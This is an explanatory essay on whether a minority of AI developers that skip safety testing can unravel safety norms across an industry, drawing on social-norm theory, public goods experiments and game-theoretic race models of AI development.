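# Can a small group of unconstrained developers unravel safety norms across an AI industry?

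## What it means for a safety norm to unravel

Companies that build advanced AI systems can test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Testing takes time and money, and companies that do it sometimes lose their lead over rivals. Where no law requires testing, each company's willingness to test depends partly on what the others do. Suppose five companies lead the field. Four hold back every new model for three months of safety testing, and the fifth releases its models as soon as they work. Can the fifth company cause the other four to give up testing just by continuing to do this?

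Discussions of this question often confuse three outcomes. A norm unravels when developers who had kept it abandon it because others do not keep it. If four companies test their models and a fifth does not, the four may stop testing too because they notice they are losing customers or because they lose patience. Alternatively, the four may keep testing while the fifth company's untested model does serious damage, so the norm survives but the harm still happens. The third possibility is that the four, their customers or a government press the fifth company until it tests as well. Evidence about one of these outcomes can be useless for another. For example, an experiment on whether people stop contributing when a neighbour contributes nothing is relevant to unravelling, but not to how much damage a single developer can do.

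### Norms and refusers

A safety norm here means a shared expectation that developers accept some cost or delay to reduce risk, which they follow partly because others do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined this dependence precisely in *The Rules We Live By*, a 2006 chapter. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know it exists and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may penalize them if they don't. If they lose either belief, they no longer prefer to follow the rule. A developer that would test its models regardless of what the rest of the industry did is following something closer to a moral rule, so a rival's failure to test gives it no reason to stop.

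Bicchieri also distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. A norm exists as long as enough people would follow it given the right expectations, even if nobody currently does, so companies that have stopped testing might start again once they trusted one another to do so. No single number counts as enough, because each person has their own threshold, and some violation is normal wherever a norm conflicts with self-interest. If one company in five refuses to comply, that doesn't prove the norm is failing; it matters whether any of the other four would restrain itself only if everybody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes such norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, and adds that researchers still poorly understand why well-established ones sometimes collapse suddenly.

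A refuser, or unconstrained developer, is a developer that does not accept the shared restraint, whatever its reasons. It may be reckless, think the danger is small, consider its own safeguards sufficient, or distrust the people proposing the restraint. For example, when the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), China called the idea a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Some companies may not know that they are refusing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company can underinvest in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences, and that a vague agreement makes it unclear what counts as breaking it.

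A developer who refuses to follow a safety norm can also be right. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises a model in which developers choose between safe and risky work. The best choice for the group depends on how much faster the risky work is and how likely it is to end in disaster. In some cases the group does best if everyone chooses the risky work, and penalties for doing so only suppress useful innovation. Developers who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about which case they are in.

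### The public goods game

Economists study the pull between private gain and common benefit with a simple experiment, the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players each receive 20 points. All four decide at the same moment how many points to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every point in the project pays 0.4 points to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. A player's earnings are therefore

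20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If all four players contribute their full 20 points, the project holds 80 points and each player earns 32. If one player withholds all 20, the project holds 60 points and each player earns 24 from it. The player who withheld also keeps the original 20 and ends up with 44, a gain of 12. The other three lose 8 points each, or 24 in total, so the group's total falls from 128 to 116.

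A player who keeps all 20 points gains 12 by doing so, whatever the others do, because each point is worth 1 to its owner if kept and 0.4 if contributed (20 × 0.6 = 12). Yet if all four players withhold their points, each ends up with 20 instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by withholding but all of them do worse if everyone withholds. It arises in this game whenever a contributed point returns less than 1 to each player but more than 1 to the group (here 4 × 0.4 = 1.6). *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) still gives four players, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6 as the traditional settings.

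When one player in this game withholds, the other three get no new financial reason to do the same. Each of them would gain 12 points by withholding, just as before. Anyone who contributes must have some motive that the payoffs leave out, such as fairness, habit or fear of punishment, and a refuser can only bring cooperation down by weakening that motive.

### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

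Other situations look similar but have a different structure. In the table, each of two developers can restrain itself or refuse to. The entries show what one of them earns, first when refusing is tempting and then when it is less tempting.

| The developer's choice | The other restrains | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse (social dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Refuse (coordination game) | 2 | 1 |

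In the social dilemma, refusing earns a developer one point more than restraint, whatever the other developer does. If the reward for refusing alone falls from 4 to 2, each developer does best by matching the other's choice. This is a coordination game of the type game theorists call a Stag Hunt. Trust matters a great deal in it, because a developer does better with restraint only if the other has a more than one-half chance, in its estimate, of choosing restraint too.

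In the coordination game, a refuser can directly change the other developers' payoffs, though one refuser may not be enough to make them abandon restraint. If each of the five developers plays the game with each of the other four and averages the results, then with one refuser, a developer that restrains itself earns 2.25 and would earn 1.75 by refusing, so the norm holds among the other four. With two refusers, each remaining developer earns 1.5 either way. With three, the remaining two earn 0.75 by restraint and could earn 1.25 by refusing, so the norm collapses.

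Askell and colleagues leave open which of the two games AI developers play. In their analysis, a company has more incentive to cooperate when it is more confident that others will cooperate and when the gains from mutual restraint are larger. It has less incentive when exploiting a rival's restraint would bring a larger advantage. Liability law, regulation and wary customers shrink that advantage, which is the change from 4 to 2 in the table. Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always worth much, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research. Scholars of arms control have faced the same ambiguity. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the arming of rival states both as a dilemma in which each state arms whatever the other does and as a Stag Hunt in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint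 from others.

In Bicchieri's theory, a norm of cooperation turns a social dilemma into a coordination game, because people who accept the norm prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, even when exploitation would earn them more money. The change lasts only while each person expects enough others to comply. Without that expectation, people return to the original dilemma. On this view, a refuser does most damage by leading the other four to doubt one another's compliance, and its own profits may matter less.

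*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) simulates groups of AI researchers who choose whether to bear the cost of following an ethical guideline. If too few in a group do so, everyone in it risks losing part of what they have. When that potential loss is small relative to the cost, universal refusal is the only stable state. When it is larger, there is usually a second stable state in which cooperators and refusers coexist, so a norm can in principle survive even if some people never follow it. But for some settings, a simulated population subject to random errors spends most of its time near universal refusal, even though the mixed state is stable against small disturbances.

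### Imitation and invasion

The researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model copy successful strategies rather than calculate their best move. Models of this kind belong to evolutionary game theory, which Han traces to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on contests between animals. A high payoff means more offspring in biology and more imitators in models of people or companies. A strategy's payoff depends on how common the other strategies are.

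LaCroix and Mohseni use a standard copying rule. The computer picks two members of the population at random, and one of them adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ × (own payoff − other's payoff))),

where λ sets how strongly payoffs matter. They set λ at 5 and give each member a starting endowment of 1. If the other member earns the same, the chance of copying is 50%. If the other earns 0.1 more, it is about 62%, and if the other earns 0.5 more, about 92%. Members sometimes copy a strategy that does worse, and now and then they switch at random, but over many rounds the better-paid strategy tends to spread.

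A strategy invades a population when it starts out rare and spreads because it earns more than the common one. Suppose a single refuser enters a population in which everyone else cooperates. In the public goods game, the refuser earns 44 points, while contributors earn 24 in the same group and 32 in groups without a refuser. Others copy the refuser, contributions shrink, and everyone's earnings fall towards 20 points. Refusal spreads even though it leaves everyone poorer, including those who refuse. In the coordination game, a lone refuser earns 2 while the others earn 3, so refusal dies out. A lone cooperator among refusers also does worse in this game, earning 0 while they earn 1, so if the norm collapses, no single developer can restore it by example.

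Imitation is a reasonable first guess about how companies that watch their competitors behave, and it requires neither anger nor a sense of fairness. It also assumes that success is visible. A developer that skips testing and has not yet had an accident looks successful, because its revenue does not reflect the risk it runs. A population of a hundred copying at random also only loosely resembles five companies making deliberate decisions. LaCroix and Mohseni offer their results as tentative hypotheses, to be combined with empirical evidence.

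### What laboratory games can and cannot say about firms

Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which paid volunteers, often students, play games. Such games have been poor predictors of what particular people do elsewhere. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) had the same participants play several standard games and face real social situations, and the games explained the real behaviour badly. They also reviewed earlier work and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in the laboratory and outside it, or about 2% of the variation between people, as reported by Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. Only 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant.

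These figures show that people who are generous in a game are not necessarily generous outside it. A separate question, and a more important one for unravelling, is whether a change that makes groups cooperate more in the laboratory also does so elsewhere. Context affects how well a game predicts behaviour outside it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez used a game in which one player divides money with a passive partner. When they made the partner someone in real need, had the players earn the money and let the two meet face to face, the game predicted donations to a street collector far better, but it predicted interest in volunteering no better than before. An experiment framed as a race between developers should therefore tell us more about AI companies than an abstract one.

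For some purposes, the choice of participants matters less than one might expect. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv compared almost the whole undergraduate body of a university with a representative sample of Americans and a pool of online workers, and found that correlations between behaviours were similar across the groups. However, Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto (2014) found in *Norms of Punishment* that letting players punish one another raised cooperation among students but not among the general population of the same area. None of these samples resembles a company board, which decides as a group and answers to investors.

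Experiments also differ from the AI industry in their stakes. People can still cooperate when a lot of money is involved. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied a television game show whose contestants played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of more than $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that would matter in ordinary life but looked tiny beside the other amounts on the show. If people judge stakes by comparison, an AI company would judge a three-month delay against the market it hopes to win, and no experiment offers prizes on that scale.

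The biggest difference is in the rules. Fehr and Gächter's players knew the payoff formula and knew that the game would last ten rounds. The experimenters shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen so that nobody could acquire a reputation. AI developers, by contrast, know who their rivals are. They can lobby for new rules, renegotiate old ones, and invest in safety by degrees. They aren't given a figure like the game's 0.4, and they disagree about how much three months of testing reduces the risk. An experiment can still show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect when one condition changes. But the share of free-riders that ruins cooperation among four students can't be used to estimate the share that would ruin it among five companies.

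## When cutting safety pays enough to spread

Economists and computer scientists use race models to study when a safety norm would survive among developers who care about money. In these formal games, developers competing for a prize choose between slower, safe work and faster, unsafe work. A developer that refuses the norm affects its rivals only by outrunning them, so any unravelling comes from the rewards for speed.

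### Racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which all the teams value at 0. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

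Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. When no team can gain by changing its choice, these two effects balance at a safety level of

µ / (e × n),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about a disaster of its own making, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before.

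Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety to compensate, and the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 42%. In that case the leader can set its safety level equal to its lead, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by giving up all precautions. A leader with a close rival therefore takes very few precautions. Adding teams can lower the risk, however. When teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

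Armstrong and colleagues calculate where all the teams end up after reacting to one another. They do not ask what happens when one team refuses to take any precautions, but the answer follows from their assumptions. If two teams have no information and µ and e both equal 1, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82 against a rival that takes full precautions, and 0.33 against one that takes none. The refuser therefore makes the other team much less safe, though its safety level doesn't fall to zero, since winning with no precautions would mean certain disaster. The refuser wins 78% of these races, and the total risk of disaster is 93%. Most of that risk comes from the refuser's own AI and would remain even if the other team never changed its behaviour.

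### How many refusers it takes

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a longer race in which the critical minority, the share of refusers above which refusing earns more than restraint, can be calculated directly. Two developers race to complete W rounds of work. Each round, they divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c per round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at speed s, so it finishes after W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and if they finish together they split it. An unsafe developer runs a risk p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. It also loses its market income for any round in which others discover its unsafe work.

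In the main example, the cost of safety (c) is 1, market income (b) is 4, speed (s) is 1.5 and the prize (B) is 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone, so market income and the cost of safety hardly matter. The speed of 1.5 is a modelling choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same figure in a version of the race for human players and language models.

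If we ignore b and c, four payoffs remain. The table lists them in units of the prize per round (B/W), where q = (1 − p) × s.

| The developer's choice | Its rival is safe | Its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which is worth s per round because it finishes sooner, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe developers split the prize.

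The value of q determines which game from the previous section the developers are playing. They are in the coordination game if q is below 1/2 and the social dilemma if q is between 1/2 and 1. If q is above 1, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. With s at 1.5, q is 1/2 when the setback risk is two thirds and 1 when the risk is one third. Askell and colleagues left open which game AI developers play. Here, the answer depends on how fast unsafe work is and how often it causes a setback for the developer that does it.

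Now suppose that developers meet at random in a large population and copy those who earn more. Let x be the share of unsafe developers. A safe developer earns an average of (1 − x)/2, because it gets something only when it meets another safe one. An unsafe developer earns q(1 − x) + (q/2)x, or q(1 − x/2). Setting the two equal gives the critical minority:

x = (1 − 2q) / (1 − q).

The formula applies when q is less than 1/2. Above that, a single refuser already earns more than the safe developers around it, and others start to copy it.

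| Setback risk p (with s = 1.5) | q | Share of refusers needed for refusal to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | A single one |
| 70% | 0.45 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 57% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 82% |

Han and colleagues do not state this formula, but it agrees with their results. They find that in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones do better when p is above 1 − 1/(3s) and the unsafe ones do better below it. The formula gives exactly one half at that boundary, which they use to define three zones. With s at 1.5, imitation leads to safe work when p is above 78%, and developers earn more that way. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to unsafe work. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and earns developers more as a group. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, though their measure of welfare counts only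 developers' earnings, not harm to the public.

These percentages describe a large population that races in random pairs, so they are a poor guide to an industry of five companies. In such a population, a safe developer can survive a few refusers because most of the rivals it meets are safe, but in a single race among five companies, the four safe ones all face the same refuser. Unless the refuser slows down, they earn nothing. Any of them could earn something by cutting safety too, so one refuser is enough to start the spread at any risk short of certain failure. Han and colleagues also analysed races among several teams drawn from a larger population. With five teams to a race, their compliance zone begins at a setback risk of 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody unsafe. By the same reasoning as before, a lone refuser can start to spread in such a population whenever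 p is below 87%. A safe developer in a race of five can expect only a fifth of the prize, so it has more to gain from trying to take all of it.

In a long race, where W is so large that the prize hardly matters, developers' income comes mainly from the market, and a third type of developer becomes important. It works safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This does not help in a short race, because the refuser's early lead decides who wins the prize, but in a long race the refuser soon faces an opponent as fast as itself. With b at 4, c at 1 and no chance of detection, these conditional developers do better than refusers in an evenly split population once p exceeds 25%, although developers as a group would earn more from unsafe work until p reaches 50%. A safety norm could therefore survive even when its followers would earn more without it. Much depends on whether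 AI companies see themselves as racing to a finish or selling products indefinitely.

### What happens to the prize after a setback

The figures also depend on the assumption that nobody else gets the prize when an unsafe winner suffers a setback. A safe developer that loses to an unsafe rival therefore earns nothing, even if the rival later fails.

Suppose instead that when a developer suffers a setback, the prize passes to a competitor that hasn't. At a setback risk of 70%, a safe developer now earns 0.7 against an unsafe rival, instead of 0, while an unsafe developer earns about 0.38. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns 0.5 and an unsafe one 0.45. Safe developers do better in both cases, so refusing is never the better choice, however many others refuse, and the critical minority of 18% disappears. At a risk of 60%, refusers can still enter, but they stop spreading at about 45%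 of the population, because beyond that point developers do better by staying safe and waiting for refusers to fail. This version is more realistic for a scandal or a failed product, which leaves the market to competitors, than for an accident that leads governments to ban the technology, which leaves nothing for anyone.

The incentive to cut safety in this race also depends on safety work slowing developers down. A lone refuser can spread whenever p is below 1 − 1/(2s), where s is its speed relative to a safe developer's. The limit is 67% if unsafe work is 50% faster, and it falls only to 55% if unsafe work is 10% faster, because even a narrow win earns the whole prize instead of half. If safe and unsafe developers finish at the same time, they split the prize, so the refuser saves only the cost of safety while still taking on the extra risk. As long as the winner takes everything, the size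 of the speed advantage matters less than whether there is one. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, small differences in speed would hardly matter.

### When the damage falls on everyone

So far, a disaster has hurt only the refuser that caused it. But many people worry about AI accidents that would hurt every developer and everyone else. Han and colleagues tested a version of the model in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the earnings of the safe developer in the same race. This changed almost nothing for short races, because the safe developer had already lost the prize and had little left to lose, and safe developers in other races were unaffected.

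If a disaster ruined all developers alike, the earnings of safe and unsafe developers would shrink by the same factor, so p would drop out of the comparison between them. Up to that common factor, safe work would earn (1 − x)/2 and unsafe work s(1 − x/2), which is always larger. Developers who copied the more profitable strategy would therefore become unsafe however great the danger. Han and colleagues don't analyse this case, but it follows from their payoffs. When refusers bear their own risk, their failures deter others from copying them, but a shared disaster would never make a refuser look worse than its more careful rivals.

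In the model by LaCroix and Mohseni, a group suffers the loss only if too few of its own members follow the guideline. Within any group, refusers do better than cooperators by exactly the amount that cooperators give up. Cooperation can still spread, because groups with enough cooperators avoid the loss and members of other groups copy them. An individual gains by cooperating only if that choice is likely to be what brings the group up to the required number.

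Suppose five companies each have an endowment of 1 and expect to lose half of it if too few of them show restraint. Restraint costs each company 0.1. If three restrained companies are enough to prevent the loss, two can refuse and save 0.1 each without harming anyone. The other three have good reason to continue, because any one that refused would save 0.1 but expect to lose 0.5, so refusal stops at two companies. But if all five must show restraint to prevent the loss, one refusal makes the other four companies' restraint useless, and each of them can save 0.1 by giving up too. The norm then unravels even though the first company to refuse took no customers from the others.

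How the harm arises therefore matters as much as the economics of the race. A safety norm can last despite a few careless developers if the risk grows with their number. But if a single careless developer is enough to cause the whole loss, the others can't protect themselves through restraint, and only motives other than avoiding that loss can sustain their restraint.

### Developers that plan ahead

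Companies that imitate profitable rivals ignore how their own choices affect the chance of disaster, which a company that plans would take into account. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that plan. Each can develop its capability at any speed from 0 to 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

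In this game, a firm that races from the edge of safety increases its profits faster and may pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown through strategies that respond only to the current state of the race, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did. Between 0.5 and 1, both mutual racing and mutual pacing are stable, where pacing means holding capabilities back to the level that safety allows. Above 1, mutual pacing remains stable but unconditional racing by both firms does not. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs and so favours restraint.

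A refuser can end restraint among planners when the shared hazard is in the middle range, because there each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a firm that holds a small lead. Against a rival that always races, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, though the difference is tiny. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same leader does better by slowing down. At a higher hazard, above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the other firms have a selfish reason for some caution whatever the refuser does.

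This reverses what happens among imitators, who ignore a danger that hurts all of them equally. Real companies probably both plan and imitate.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to three AI labs going through a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs complete this period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint returns. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, but it can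 show how labs would respond to one another if these figures were right.

In this model, if only one of the three labs adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan warns that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided. Averaging over two ways of doing the calculation, Gan attributes 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each lab counting only its own share of the danger. The contest's share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

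Restraint may also delay a lab less than it seems to. In Gan's calibration, a lab that halves its research share takes only 22.1 months instead of 18, because computing capacity keeps growing and a slower lab has more of it at each later stage. Sharing can also help, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, but unlike shared findings, that knowledge doesn't close the gap between labs.

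How much a company minds losing is crucial in all of these races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows this with a model of two rivals who can either race or observe a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is now the size of the winner's advantage. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.85. If two equally capable rivals both observe the moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. If W is above 0.15, a rival that breaks it can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. So when W is below 0.3, neither rival has any reason to break the moratorium, however much speed it would gain. If the loser gets nothing, W is 1 and the moratorium is worth only 0.5 to each rival, so a large enough speed advantage makes racing worthwhile.

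Most of these games have identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the symmetric two-player race standard in economic models of this kind. Real refusers, however, often differ from their rivals in how they judge the danger. Suppose one developer believes the setback risk is 30% and the others correctly believe it is 80%. By its own estimate the developer should refuse, but in the population that Han and colleagues describe it would then earn less than the others. It can keep refusing, but they have no reason to copy it. If the developer is right about the risk and the others are wrong, it will earn more and they will copy it.

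### Whether customers and courts can hold the line

Safety norms might hold without a formal agreement if customers desert companies that sell unsafe products and courts make those companies pay for the damage. Two related groups of researchers have built models that help show when this would work.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, consider users who decide whether to adopt AI, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Safe development earns more than unsafe development by

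u × x × z − c,

where u is the penalty for unsafe work, x the share of users who adopt AI, z the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c the cost of safety. In their examples u is 1.5 and c is 0.5, so safety pays only if x times z is more than one third. If no regulator enforces the rules, unsafe development is always cheaper by c. Users cannot correct this by refusing to buy, because they cannot tell one developer from another in this model, and a boycott hurts safe developers as much as unsafe ones.

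Users can still help indirectly. Alalawi and colleagues add discerning users, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt AI, so discerning users give them a reason to impose the penalties that deter developers from cutting safety. When enforcement costs 0.5 and the funding is 4, this produces safe products and widespread trust. It fails when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding covers.

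*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to market discipline by letting users check the developer directly. A user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product. Others check it and stop using it once they find it unsafe, and some of these check only occasionally after the developer has earned their trust. In the main example, a developer earns 4 per round from each user who adopts, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1.

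An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, while a safe one earns 3.5. The unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round from users who check every round, because those users leave after the first. If everyone else adopts without checking, safety becomes more profitable once just over 11% of users check every round. A minority of users who check can therefore protect the rest, as long as a developer loses more when they leave than it saves by cutting safety.

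Keeping that minority vigilant is difficult. When all products are safe, users who check bear a cost and learn nothing new, so they gradually stop, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues simulated this with different costs of checking, for users who gain 4 from a safe product. When the cost was low, developers soon became safe and remained so. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then stopped adopting AI altogether. Without any checking, universal safety was stable only if the penalty for unsafe work exceeded the cost of safety.

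In those simulations, users and developers imitated their more successful peers. Bashir and colleagues also ran a version in which each learned by trial and error. Safe development held up better in this version, and in the basic setting it disappeared completely only when the cost of checking was 2. Because learners keep experimenting, some checking always continues, and even a few who check can make unsafe development unprofitable. When the researchers increased the amount of experimentation tenfold, 56% of developers remained safe even at that cost.

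In these models, market discipline works only if customers can easily find out whether a product is safe and suffer if it is not. Independent evaluations and published test results help with the first condition. The second often fails for the most serious risks. A software company may be happy with a model that writes its code, while the victims of an attack carried out with the same model are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Bashir and colleagues find that if an unsafe product still benefits its buyer, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, there is a stable outcome in which everybody uses unsafe AI.

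Liability could make up for this by charging the developer for harm to outsiders, but the charge has to be large enough. In Bashir and colleagues' model, a penalty only needs to exceed the cost of safety, because the developer has no rival to beat. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model also does not fully capture the race between companies. In the short race that Han and colleagues describe, safety costs 1 per round, but at a setback risk of 50%, a lone developer that skips safety earns about 75 per round from the prize while safe developers earn 50. A court or regulator would have to take away about 25 per round to make skipping safety unprofitable, so a fine just above the cost of safety would not be enough.

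## How cautious developers respond to one that cuts corners

In race models, developers give up safety because rivals who skip it earn more. A developer might also stop safety testing for reasons that have little to do with profit. It may resent paying for tests that a competitor skips, or see no point in being careful alone. Experimenters can measure how strong such motives are with the public goods game, because one player's free-riding gives the others no new financial reason to withhold their contributions.

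### Contributing if others do

Watching people play a public goods game shows what they do in the situations that arise, but not what they would have done in others. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) addressed this with the strategy method, in which players decide in advance how they would act in every possible situation. The game had the usual four players with 20 tokens each. Each player first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table with the amount they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

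A die roll then determined which player in each group would have their table count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and the fourth player contributed whatever they had entered in the row for 6. Any row could cost real money, so players had a reason to answer honestly. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Someone who cared only about money would enter 0 in every row.

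Of the 44 students who took part in Zurich, 13 (30%) did exactly that. Another 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Six more matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then contributed less as the others contributed more. Most conditional cooperators wanted to contribute, but slightly less than the others did. Only four of them matched the others exactly in every row, and just 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the average they were responding to.

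### Decline among willing contributors

That small difference can ruin cooperation even without free-riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Players also guessed each time what the others in their group would contribute. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 tokens per round.

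The average of all the players' tables came close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. If they start at 8 tokens, they contribute 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and eventually settle at about 1.7. Contributions fall even though nobody in this group is a free-rider, because each player contributes less than they expect from the others, who see this and lower their own contributions. If everyone matched exactly, contributions would stay at 8.

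The real decline was slower than this, partly because players changed their expectations gradually. In forming a new guess, they gave a weight of about 0.57 to their previous guess and 0.42 to what the others had just contributed. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to find out what caused the decline. When simulated players formed expectations as the real ones did but contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions hardly moved. When they matched only part of what they expected, contributions fell, and almost as fast when everyone had the same average table as when some were free-riders and others were not. The differences between people mattered only in the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free-riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it, and they list punishment and communication among the possible remedies.

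This makes it harder to blame a refuser when a norm fails. If safety testing shrank across an industry after one company gave it up, the other companies might already have been cutting back. Experimenters have to compare groups with and without a refuser to find out how much difference one makes.

### Adding free-riders to a group

De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple?*, used the strategy method to identify selfish players and conditional cooperators, then put them in groups of three with different numbers of each. Groups with more selfish players did worse because the selfish players contributed less and the conditional cooperators grouped with them also contributed less. The drop in conditional cooperators' contributions grew with the number of selfish players. Whether players knew the types in their group made little difference.

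An earlier draft, *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), gives a rough idea of the effect sizes. The 102 participants received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and every token contributed paid each group member 0.5. The table shows the average contribution per person in the first round.

| Selfish players in the group | Players knew the group's make-up | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
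| None | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| One | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Two | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Three | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Among players who knew the make-up of their group, one selfish member seems to have lowered the average contribution from 16.0 to 9.1. Most of this drop could come from the selfish player's own low contribution. If that player contributed nothing and the other two still contributed 16 each, the average would be 10.7. The remaining drop of 1.6 must come from the conditional cooperators, who contributed at most 13.6 each, and less if the selfish player contributed anything.

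However, the figure of 16.0 comes from only nine people, who were unusually generous to begin with. In a trial round, before they were told about their group, they contributed 13.8 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 for the conditional cooperators in the same kind of group who never learned its make-up. Where players did not know the make-up, one selfish member lowered the average by only 1.3 tokens, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The draft reported that knowing the make-up raised contributions, but the published paper found that its results did not depend on this knowledge.

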